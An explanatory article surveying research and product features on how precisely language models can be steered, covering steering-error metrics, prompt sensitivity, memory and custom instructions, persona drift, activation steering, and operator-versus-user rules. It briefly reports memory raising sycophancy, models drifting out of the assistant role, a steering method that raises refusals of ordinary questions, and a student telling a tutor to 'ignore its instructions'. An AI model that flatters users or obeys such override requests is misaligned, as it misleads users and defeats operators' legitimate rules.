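In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) score a text from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, such as reading difficulty and formality. The text and the user's goal are then both points in a space with one dimension for each attribute. When a model changes a starting text to meet the goal, the steering error is the straight-line distance from the result to the goal. A model's steerability is this error averaged over many starting texts and goals, so a lower number is better.

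The error has two parts. Miscalibration means going too far, or not far enough, along the line from s to g. Orthogonality is movement at right angles to that line, and it measures side effects. Chang and colleagues divide each part by a different length:

- miscalibration = error along the line from s to g ÷ distance from s to g
- orthogonality = error at right angles to that line ÷ distance from s to r

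An overshoot of a given size therefore counts for more when the user asked for a small change.

Suppose a text scores 0.5 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality. On the paper's scale, that difficulty is roughly eighth grade in a US school. The user wants a sixth-grade version with the same formality, so the goal is (0.3, 0.5). The model returns a text at (0.2, 0.7), which is closer to fifth grade and noticeably more formal than the original.

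The result is 0.1 too low on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. The user asked for difficulty to fall by 0.2 and it fell by 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. With the unrequested 0.2 rise in formality, the text moved √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 in total, so the orthogonality is 0.2 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.55. This is also the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, which is about 34 degrees here.

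### The rewriting experiment

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, and set 32 goals for each, making 2,048 requests. They scored four attributes with fixed formulas: reading difficulty (based on word and sentence length), formality (based on the mix of parts of speech), vocabulary variety, and word count. Each request named three attributes to change. A typical one told the model to make a text "longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", and to change nothing else. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and the scoring grouped changes into matching bins, so the models did not lose points for small misses within a bin.

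The goals covered the space evenly, whereas test sets built from real chats contain many requests for text that is longer and more formal but few for text that is shorter and more formal. A model could do well on such a set and still fail users who make the rarer request.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1; the newest came out in April 2025. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.452, while choosing attribute levels at random would score 0.770. Larger models were better at judging how much to change the text. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Size did little to reduce side effects. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B, so a typical rewrite was about 46 degrees off course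 and moved roughly as far sideways as in the requested direction.

When a request names three attributes, orthogonality includes errors in the balance between them as well as side effects. If a user asks for a text that is much longer and slightly more formal, and only the length changes, orthogonality goes up even though no other attribute changed.

Chang and colleagues found that when requests to Llama-3.3-70B specified reading difficulty but not formality, harder texts tended to be more formal too. The model also had a higher median error when users wanted difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they wanted them to move in the same direction (0.404). Harder English is often more formal, but a writer can separate the two, for example by using short sentences full of nouns.

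### What reduces the error

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, of which only the first, rewording the prompt, is easy for an ordinary user. When they added concrete advice, such as using fewer contractions, and removed the instruction to change nothing else, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. That instruction may have made the model too cautious. Side effects remained severe with every style of prompt they tried, including those that explicitly forbade other changes.

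The second remedy, best-of-N sampling, generates N answers and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four answers to choose from, the small Llama model reached a median error of 0.404, slightly lower than GPT-4.1's error with one. So the small model can produce better rewrites, but seldom on the first attempt. After that, each doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031. A user can imitate this method by asking a few times, but has to judge the answers without the researchers' formulas.

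Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. This test was simpler, with only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and one requested change at a time, so the averages below are not comparable with the earlier figures.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
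| Before training, best of 128 tries | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to reduce orthogonality | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training greatly improved calibration but did not reduce average side effects. The untrained model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because the model returned the text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests, which avoided side effects but ignored the request. After training, the model stopped doing this.

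One of the trained model's rewrites shows the limits of the formulas. Asked to make a news story less formal, the model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added a lot of filler. The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, so the text's score on the difficulty formula rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. Many readers would probably not find the slangy version harder to read. The researchers checked their formulas against a language model's judgments, and the two agreed on the direction of change in 67% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the attribute. That level of agreement is enough to show a general pattern, but some of the measured side effects may be ones that no reader would notice.

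### Why a good instruction-following score can hide this

Many tests of instruction following grade each answer as pass or fail. In the worked example, the model would pass a test of whether the text became easier to read, even though it overshot by half the requested change and made the text more formal. A model that made these errors in every answer would still score 100%.

A high correlation can also make a model look more precise than it is. In one test in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026), the correlation between the positivity requested and the positivity of the resulting text was 0.94, but each extra point requested raised the text's positivity by only about 0.26 points. Texts meant to express joy were more positive than texts meant to express mild contentment, but the difference was much too small.

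An average error also needs a baseline for comparison. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for measuring how controllable a model is, tested small open models on formality requests spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even a 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, which is about the same error as always aiming for 0.5 regardless of the request.

### Vague words and exact numbers

Some miscalibration comes from the request itself, because "slightly" has no agreed size. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had it turn each one into a percentage of working time. The model chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" in all 30 runs for each word. "Moderately" usually produced 45%, less than "slightly", and "drastically"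 produced 70%.

Stating the current figure changed the results. When the prompt said that innovation already took up 75% of the time, all ten words Tabach tested led to the same typical answer, 80%. When the prompt gave the figure as 0% or 5%, the typical gap between the weaker and stronger words was about 40 percentage points. A user who learns what "significantly" does in one situation therefore can't count on it to have the same effect in another. Tabach tested only one model on one artificial task, and nobody has checked how people would rank the ten words.

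When Tabach asked for an exact percentage, the model set exactly that. This works when the model only has to fill in a number, but writing a whole text that meets a numerical target is much harder. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked models for passages at a set reading level, usually a band two school grades wide. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each met the target 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast met it 21.1% of the time. The models came closer on length, missing by 7% to 12% on average, but the researchers' software helped by raising the requested word count to offset a known tendency to write too little, and by trying again when the result was far off.

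Results were much better when ordinary code did the measuring. A program calculated the reading level, prompted the model to replace particular words or restructure sentences, and rejected any edit that lost too many names, numbers or keywords. It repeated this up to five times, and 92.5% to 98.8% of the final texts fell within the target band. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the program started from existing passages instead of having the model write new ones, and it aimed directly at the formula used to judge success. Still, a user can do something similar by hand by checking a draft with a free readability tool and then asking for specific edits.

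### How far a prompt can push a model

Chang and colleagues measure whether a model reaches a target. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) instead ask how far a prompt can move a model away from its usual behaviour. They define prompt steerability as a shift in the distribution of a model's behaviour, meaning how often it behaves one way or another over many questions.

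Their test covers 32 traits, such as agreeableness, political views, and whether the ends justify the means. The researchers put one or more statements about a trait in the system prompt as "principles", for instance that it is important to do a thorough job. They then asked the model whether it would make other statements about the same trait. They used the yes and no answers to estimate how strongly the model showed the trait with and without the principles.

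The steerability index is the distance the principles moved the model towards one extreme, divided by the distance between the two extremes. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time. If one friendly principle raises this to 90%, the index in that direction is 0.1. If one hostile principle lowers it to 30%, the index in the other direction is 0.5.

The six models, all small and available in 2024, were usually easier to steer towards less of a trait than towards more of it. After a single principle, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 towards more of a trait or 0.56 towards less. Phi-3-mini moved 0.10 and 0.31, while Granite-13B was nearly even at 0.12 and 0.15.

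Part of the imbalance arises because Llama-3-8B had less room to rise than to fall. Its score could fall by an average of 0.56 only if it started at least that far up the scale, which leaves at most 0.44 above it. A model's default therefore limits how much a prompt can raise its score. A user who wants a very agreeable assistant to be more agreeable may see little change, and the index will be low even if the model moves as far as possible. Adding more principles usually moved the models further, but for Phi-3-medium it sometimes had the opposite effect.

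A model can score high on the index and still be hard to steer precisely. When Llama-3-8B was given the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", it answered a question about starting arguments with "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". This large shift counts as good steerability on the index, but it would be far too much for someone who wanted a slightly blunter assistant.

### General and specific requests

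*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, introduces SteerEval, a test of whether prompts work for broad requests but fail for detailed ones. The test has three levels. The first sets what to express, such as enthusiasm. The second adds how to express it, for example with celebratory emphasis, and the third requires a particular detail, such as the word "hooray".

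The researchers compared prompting with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the requested quality, for following the rest of the instruction, and for fluency. The table shows the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact detail |
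|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Activation steering (DiffMean, a simple method) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Activation steering (RePS, a trained method) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, control often gets worse at finer levels. This is mostly true of activation steering, which users of ChatGPT or Claude can't do, while prompts worked well at finer levels too. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed broadly the same pattern, except that a plain prompt for exact details of language style scored only 2.1 on the Llama model. Adding three examples raised this to about 3.2. All three models date from 2024. *RealControlBench* (October 2026), which covers tasks such as reasoning and tool use, also found prompting a strong competitor to internal methods, and warned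 that gains in the targeted behaviour can come with losses in accuracy.

These results are compatible with the poor ones from the rewriting experiment. SteerEval measures whether a text is enthusiastic or contains "hooray", but not whether it is 20% more enthusiastic or whether its vocabulary has also become simpler. A prompt can fairly reliably get a particular quality or word into an answer, but is much less reliable for controlling how much of a quality the answer has without changing anything else.

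Both experiments also use single requests that the model has no reason to refuse. They don't test standing instructions, which the model has to keep following throughout a long conversation, or requests that conflict with a developer's rules.

### Rewording the same request

Users who don't get the answer they want often rephrase their prompt. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that GPT-3's performance varied drastically with the phrasing of a prompt and even the order of its examples. Later models don't need such carefully built prompts, but they are still sensitive to phrasing, the requested format and the available tools.

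*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six multiple-choice tests, where a change of wording should not change the right answer. It recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each kind of change. With paraphrasing, the largest drops averaged 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5. With changes such as typos and odd spacing, they averaged 6.49 points for Claude and 9.32 for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its usual settings. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them tidier than what people type. Each test ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

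Open-ended writing seems to be more sensitive, even in models from late 2026. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature, then reworded the request in five ways. Three AI judges counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry or movement, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The scores below, out of 10, are for four of the models and three of the rewordings.

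| Model | "a creature that lives on an alien planet" (original) | "a creature that lives on another planet" | "a living being that evolved on a planet other than Earth" | "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.1 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

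Each rewording had only ten answers, so small differences mean little. But all ten models scored higher with "organism" than with the original prompt, by an average of 2.4 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. The rewording that kept "creature" and made only small changes moved scores by only about half a point on average. The effect of "organism" may not be a fault, because the word covers plants, fungi and microbes, which few people would call creatures, and a stranger answer is a reasonable response to a different request. Users may treat two words as interchangeable even though the model's training has given them quite different associations.

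Rewording a question can have little effect when the meaning stays fixed and the choice is narrow. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the questions, and two other models checked that the facts and options were still the same. Across 262 pairs of questions, the researchers found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living being first. Individual answers could still have changed in both directions, with the changes cancelling out.

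These late-2026 tests show how much wording matters, but they don't measure whether a model changes an attribute by the requested amount. Results from Chang and colleagues' test seem not to have been published for GPT-6 or the newest Claude models, so it is unclear how much more precise models have become since April 2025. Because sampling is random, anyone comparing two wordings on their own task should run each several times in fresh chats.

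## Do saved settings and memory hold over time?

Saved settings and memory spare users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from repeating a request in each conversation. But the model still has to follow the request in every answer, and it doesn't always do so.

### The controls available in late 2026

The most general control is the custom instructions box, which Claude's settings label "Instructions for Claude". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar box in Gemini, and users can also ask Gemini to remember something during a chat. Claude users can write separate instructions for a project, a group of related chats. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains that these apply only inside that project.

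ChatGPT also has six ready-made personalities besides its default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In OpenAI's own examples, the Efficient answer to "Do ants farm fungi?" is four plain sentences, while the Cynical one ends with a dig at people who can't keep a houseplant alive. A personality applies to how ChatGPT talks to the user, so someone who picks Friendly and asks for Python code should still get ordinary code.

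In December 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT settings called characteristics, which control warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can set each only to "more", "less" or "default", according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines "less" warmth as a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness, apparently to avoid the side effects that single requests often have. OpenAI promises only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style.

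A saved setting also lasts only as long as the feature behind it. In 2026, Anthropic began to withdraw Claude's menu of styles. *Styles are moving to skills* explains that Anthropic will remove the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles and convert styles that users wrote themselves into skills, which are saved instructions that a user can call up with a command. The converted skills are off until the user enables them. A user who misses the notice may find that Claude has gone back to its default style, even though neither the model nor the user's wishes have changed.

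### What follows from using text

Most of these controls work by adding text to the context. OpenAI tells developers who want the effect of custom instructions to write a system message instead, and its *Shaping your agent's personality* compares ChatGPT's personalities to descriptions that developers put in their prompts. In an earlier version of its notice about styles, Anthropic said it planned to disable any skills beyond the first 30 "to prevent your prompt from bloating".

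A saved request is still a prompt, so it can't guarantee a particular answer, and it may conflict with other text in the context. OpenAI warns that a saved memory that the user prefers serious answers can weaken or override the chosen personality. A user who selects the Quirky personality and gets serious replies may blame that setting when the cause is a memory saved months earlier.

Models also follow some kinds of requests more reliably than others. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured how often seven models followed various rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, avoided a list of banned keywords more than 99% of the time. They avoided unsubstantiated superlatives only 75% and 71% of the time, respectively, and hit a target range for reading ease 60% and 54% of the time. A saved ban on the word "revolutionary" will therefore probably work better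 than a saved request not to exaggerate.

### Many instructions at once

A model that rarely breaks any single instruction will often break at least one when given several. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one instruction at a time. The model avoided forbidden words in 95% of cases, followed an instruction about bullet points in 88%, and wrote the right number of paragraphs in 87%. If these failures were independent, GPT-4o would follow all three instructions in about 73% of its answers (0.95 × 0.88 × 0.87). Under the same assumption, a model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time would follow all ten in about 60% of its answers.

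IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, used far more instructions. Each prompt asked for a business report that included every word on a list, and the longest list had 500 words. With that list, the best of the 20 models included 68% of the words. The two strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were nearly perfect with lists of up to about 150 words and then got worse, while weaker models declined much sooner. Models tended to include words near the start of the list more often than later ones.

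Few people save close to 150 instructions, so these results are fairly reassuring about a short list of simple rules. But including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow, and it seldom conflicts with including another. Instructions such as "be brief" and "explain your reasoning" require the model to compromise between them. The model also has to follow the provider's own instructions, which can run to thousands of words.

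OpenAI now allows 5,000 characters of custom instructions on most paid plans, up from 1,500 in June 2026. The extra space is useful for background information, but the more rules a user adds, the more likely the model is to fail to follow one.

### Long conversations

A model may follow a standing instruction at the start of a chat but drift from it later. In 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues gave chatbots a system prompt, held conversations with them, and checked whether they still followed the prompt. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. The researchers linked this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its context, because the models gave less weight to the opening instructions as a conversation grew. Both models are now very old, and newer ones probably follow their instructions for longer.

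Laban and colleagues studied a related problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete requests, such as programming tasks, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole request at once.

The researchers ran each task many times to find out whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile, roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that scores 90 on a good run and 70 on a bad one has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 20. In the split conversations, aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details,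 gave a full answer too early, and then built on their own mistakes.

Real users don't usually say what they want one fact at a time, so the researchers checked whether the gradual pace was to blame. They split 31 requests into two to eight pieces and tested two models. Both got lost even when the request came in just two pieces.

The simulated user in this experiment was adding new requirements, not relying on old ones, so the experiment doesn't show that saved instructions fade. When Laban and colleagues put all the requirements into a single message, performance almost fully recovered. So when a chat has gone wrong, starting a new one with a complete list of requirements is likely to work better than adding another correction. It also puts any custom instructions back near the end of a short context.

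Context windows have grown since then, but a model can still fail to follow an instruction that fits in its window. Anthropic's reminders to Claude in long conversations suggest that the company still sees some risk of drift.

### The pull of the default character

Some requests fail because they conflict with habits from training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tested whether models could stop acting like knowledgeable, helpful assistants. They told each model to play a student who was either good or bad at maths, then gave it school maths problems. Qwen-2.5-14B got 92.5% right as the good student and 91% right as the bad one.

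Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 83.5% as the good student to 43% as the bad one, and Olmo-3.1-32B's fell from 89% to 19%. But all three Qwen models barely changed, so how strongly a model keeps to its default character seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it, not just on its size.

The researchers' remedy acts on the scores that a model gives each possible next token. They run the model twice, once with the user's chosen system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and combine the results:

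adjusted score = custom score + α × (custom score − default score)

The number α sets the strength of the system prompt, and at zero the prompt works as usual. For example, a model playing a six-year-old might be asked at what temperature iron melts. With the child prompt, "1,538" scores 3 and "really" (the start of "really hot") scores 2. With the default prompt, they score 4 and 0. If these are the only two options, the model picks "1,538" about 73% of the time under the child prompt. With α = 1, the scores become 2 for "1,538" and 4 for "really", so the model picks "really" about 88% of the time.

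With α = 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's score fell to 11% as the bad student, but it also fell to 75.5% as the good student. A similar trade-off appeared when the researchers told models to answer questions on only one subject. Setting α = 1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 61%, but it also lowered the model's acceptance of on-topic questions from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues describe on-topic acceptance as stable or rising, which their own results contradict. The method also needs the model's raw scores, so people can use it on open models but not in the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

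Another paper from January 2026, *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, looked for the default character inside three open models. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, while the models played 275 characters. The activations differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the usual assistant. Shifting the activations towards those of the usual assistant made the models harder to talk into other roles, while shifting them away made the models take on other identities more readily.

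They also found that models could leave the assistant role even when no one asked them to. Conversations about coding kept the models close to the role, while emotional, therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away from it. Users may have trouble getting a different character, yet the default one may change over a long, personal chat even if they are happy with it.

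### The em dash

ChatGPT used em dashes so heavily that many readers came to treat them as a sign of AI writing. For a long time, it often kept using them even after users asked it to stop, both in chats and in custom instructions. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would now comply if users told it in their custom instructions not to use em dashes.

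The fix applied to users who asked for it and left the default unchanged. Altman didn't give a failure rate from before or after the fix, or explain how OpenAI made it. Users' reactions were mixed.

The earlier failures to avoid em dashes are odd, because *When Instructions Multiply* found that GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas every time, and commas are much harder to avoid. One likely reason for the difference is that the comma ban was the only instruction and came with the request, while the em dash ban was in custom instructions, further from the request and among other text. Developers also have good reason to train models to follow comma bans, which are a standard item in tests of instruction following.

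OpenAI does not seem to have published a before-and-after test of the fix, and individual complaints can't show how well it works. Suppose ChatGPT now avoids em dashes in 99% of replies when told to. Someone who gets 50 replies a week would still have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one em dash in that time, and could fairly complain about it. A small trial can also make the fix look better than it is. If a user checks 20 replies and finds no em dashes, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

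The results for banned keywords suggest that leading models can now follow simple bans very reliably within a single request. They don't show whether ChatGPT still follows a ban on em dashes in the fortieth message of a chat, or in a document it writes using several tools. Providers have similar trouble with their own models' habits. For example, Anthropic bans the word "genuinely" in Claude's system prompt.

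### Memory as steering that users did not choose

Users know what is in the custom instructions they write, but memory can change later answers without their asking. Suppose a user asks for gluten-free recipes for a dinner guest, and the product wrongly records that the user avoids gluten. Months later, the user might get a narrower list of restaurants and not know why.

Correct notes can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced a new memory system in June 2026, says that ChatGPT's saved memories often became stale. In one example, a user back from Singapore asks where to get takeaway that night, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore. The new system is supposed to rewrite a note about an upcoming trip once the dates have passed, so that ChatGPT treats the trip as finished.

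The same announcement compares answers with and without memory. When asked what to buy for underwater flash photography, ChatGPT without memory listed parts for several camera brands. With memory, it looked up the user's own equipment and recommended a particular trigger made for it. OpenAI chose these examples, but they show that memory can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone.

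OpenAI also published scores from its own tests. The figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
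| Keeping up with the passage of time | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

This is a large improvement, though the newest system still failed more than a quarter of the tests on preferences. The recall test used prompts that needed a stored fact, so a high score doesn't measure how often ChatGPT brings up a stored fact when it shouldn't.

Users who turn on memory for convenience may also get more flattering answers. In an independent study, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models answered with and without information from them. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

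In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined users' saved memories and found that about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, while the rest held something more personal. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, but it doesn't save notes on subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

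In March 2026, Google said Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature could use a subscriber's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history as well as chats. At the time, it was open only to adults in the US, who had to choose which apps to connect.

### Checking and deleting what a product remembers

Users can inspect and correct memory in all three products, but deleting something usually takes more than one step.

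| Task | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See or correct stored information | Memory summary or list of saved memories | List of topics in the memory settings | Saved information in the settings |
| Get an answer without it | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Pause memory | Turn off Personal Intelligence for the chat, or select "Try without personalization" |
| Remove it fully | Delete the memory, the original chat and any other source | Delete the memory as well as the chat | Delete the chats and disconnect the app that holds it |

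OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a "Sources" list that may appear below an answer and show which chats, memories or files ChatGPT used. This provides some of the information missing from a plain list of stored notes, but both the "Sources" list and the memory summary may be incomplete. Users could easily misread the option "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original source. Even with memory off, OpenAI can use some context for safety in rare, high-risk cases.

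Until a change in 2026, deleting a conversation with Claude also removed what Claude had learned from it. Since then, the memory stays until the user deletes it separately. Anthropic acknowledged that the move to the new system might have lost some memories, and let users export their old ones until 9 September 2026. Someone who relied on Claude to remember a preference might have had to notice that it was missing and paste it back in.

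If a user turns off Personal Intelligence halfway through a Gemini chat, the earlier personalised answers stay in the context, and Gemini can still use them. The rough test of asking again without personalisation therefore works better in a new chat.

### Adjusting activations instead of writing requests

Some preferences are hard to express in a written request. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone on a low income who asks for a restaurant because "I want to treat myself!" A chatbot may suggest a Michelin-starred one because it doesn't know what a treat means to that person. Users may not know how to describe their own taste either, since "I like luxury" means little without a comparison to other people's tastes.

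The researchers, most of them at Google, tried activation steering instead. They had GPT-4o write example answers for each end of a scale, such as budget and luxury, and recorded an open model's activations as it processed them. From these they calculated a steering vector v, a list of numbers that points from "budget" to "luxury" inside the model. While the model writes, the software changes its activations h as follows:

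new h = h + d × v

Here d is the user's preference. A positive value gives more luxurious suggestions, a negative value gives cheaper ones, and zero leaves the model alone. The researchers built three chatbots that set d in different ways:

- Select gives the user a slider.
- Calibrate shows pairs of answers before the conversation, asks which is better, and adjusts d after each choice.
- Learn starts without any setup and changes d during the chat. If a user complains that a suggestion costs too much, the software estimates how dissatisfied the message sounds and which way to move, then shifts d towards "budget". It shows the user the current value.

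Fourteen people tried all three on tasks such as choosing a present or planning a holiday in Paris. The steered chatbots matched participants' underlying preferences better than one that relied on prompts alone. Participants' favorite design varied with how much they valued control, ease of use and being able to see what the system was doing. Fourteen people are too few to show which design most people would prefer.

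Activation steering may suit lasting settings because the software adds the vector every time the model produces a token, so the preference takes up no space in the context and can't get lost in a long conversation. But Bo and colleagues only tested people's first conversations with a chatbot, so their study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts over months of use. Someone also has to prepare each scale in advance. The team made five, for cost, ambiance, age, time of day and culture, whereas a written instruction can ask for anything. And as the SteerEval results showed, steering can set a general tone but is often worse than a prompt at producing an exact detail, so it is more promising for a warmth slider than for a ban on em dashes.

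## What happens when a user's wishes conflict with the developer's rules?

Sometimes a model doesn't do what a user asks because the provider or an operator has told it to do something else. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how the companies want their models to settle such conflicts. Both generally rank the provider above the operator and the operator above the user, but they differ in how they protect users from operators.

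### Who can change what

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, by OpenAI (2025), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

- **Root** rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most are bans, for example on helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
- **System** rules also come from OpenAI, but it can vary them between products or groups of users, such as by age.
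- **Developer** instructions come from the operator.
- **User** instructions come from the person in the chat.
- **Guidelines** are OpenAI's weakest defaults, which context alone can change. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

When instructions conflict, those from a higher level override those from a lower one, and later instructions override earlier ones at the same level. Commands in web pages and quoted text have no authority by default.

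OpenAI also places some of its own defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, at the user level. Users and operators can change these only with an explicit instruction because, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where instructions run out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". However, the rule about limiting the side effects of a model's actions, such as deleted files, moved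 from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers memory. Preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining good judgment than on rules. It has a short list of hard constraints that nobody can lift. Beyond those, Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow even an odd instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason.

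| Who can make the change | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in a conversation | Root rules | Hard constraints, such as never helping with weapons that could cause mass casualties |
| Operators | Defaults below the system level, such as tone and permitted topics | Claude's defaults, and how much freedom users have to change them |
| Users | Tone, format and point of view, unless the operator has fixed them | Some defaults, such as swearing or harsh feedback, unless the operator has restricted them |

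The constitution lets operators limit what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks.

OpenAI's root and system rules also bind operators. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the February 2025 version barred developers from having a model pose as neutral while pushing an agenda. But some of OpenAI's promises cover only its own consumer products. It commits to being open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour in ChatGPT, but only encourages operators to do the same. The Spec notes that users can always go to ChatGPT for a transparent experience, though this is little help to customers whose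 bank offers only one chatbot.

### A request for blunt criticism

Suppose a company runs a writing app for beginners on one of these models and instructs the model to keep an encouraging tone. A user then pastes in a short story and asks for brutal criticism.

A user who asks ChatGPT for harsh feedback should get it when no operator is involved. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the similar example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that generally outranks the Spec's default against abuse. In an app whose operator requires an encouraging tone, the model should stay encouraging because the operator's instruction outranks the user's. The Spec has a comparable case about a maths tutor whose operator allows only hints. When a student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the approved reply offers another hint.

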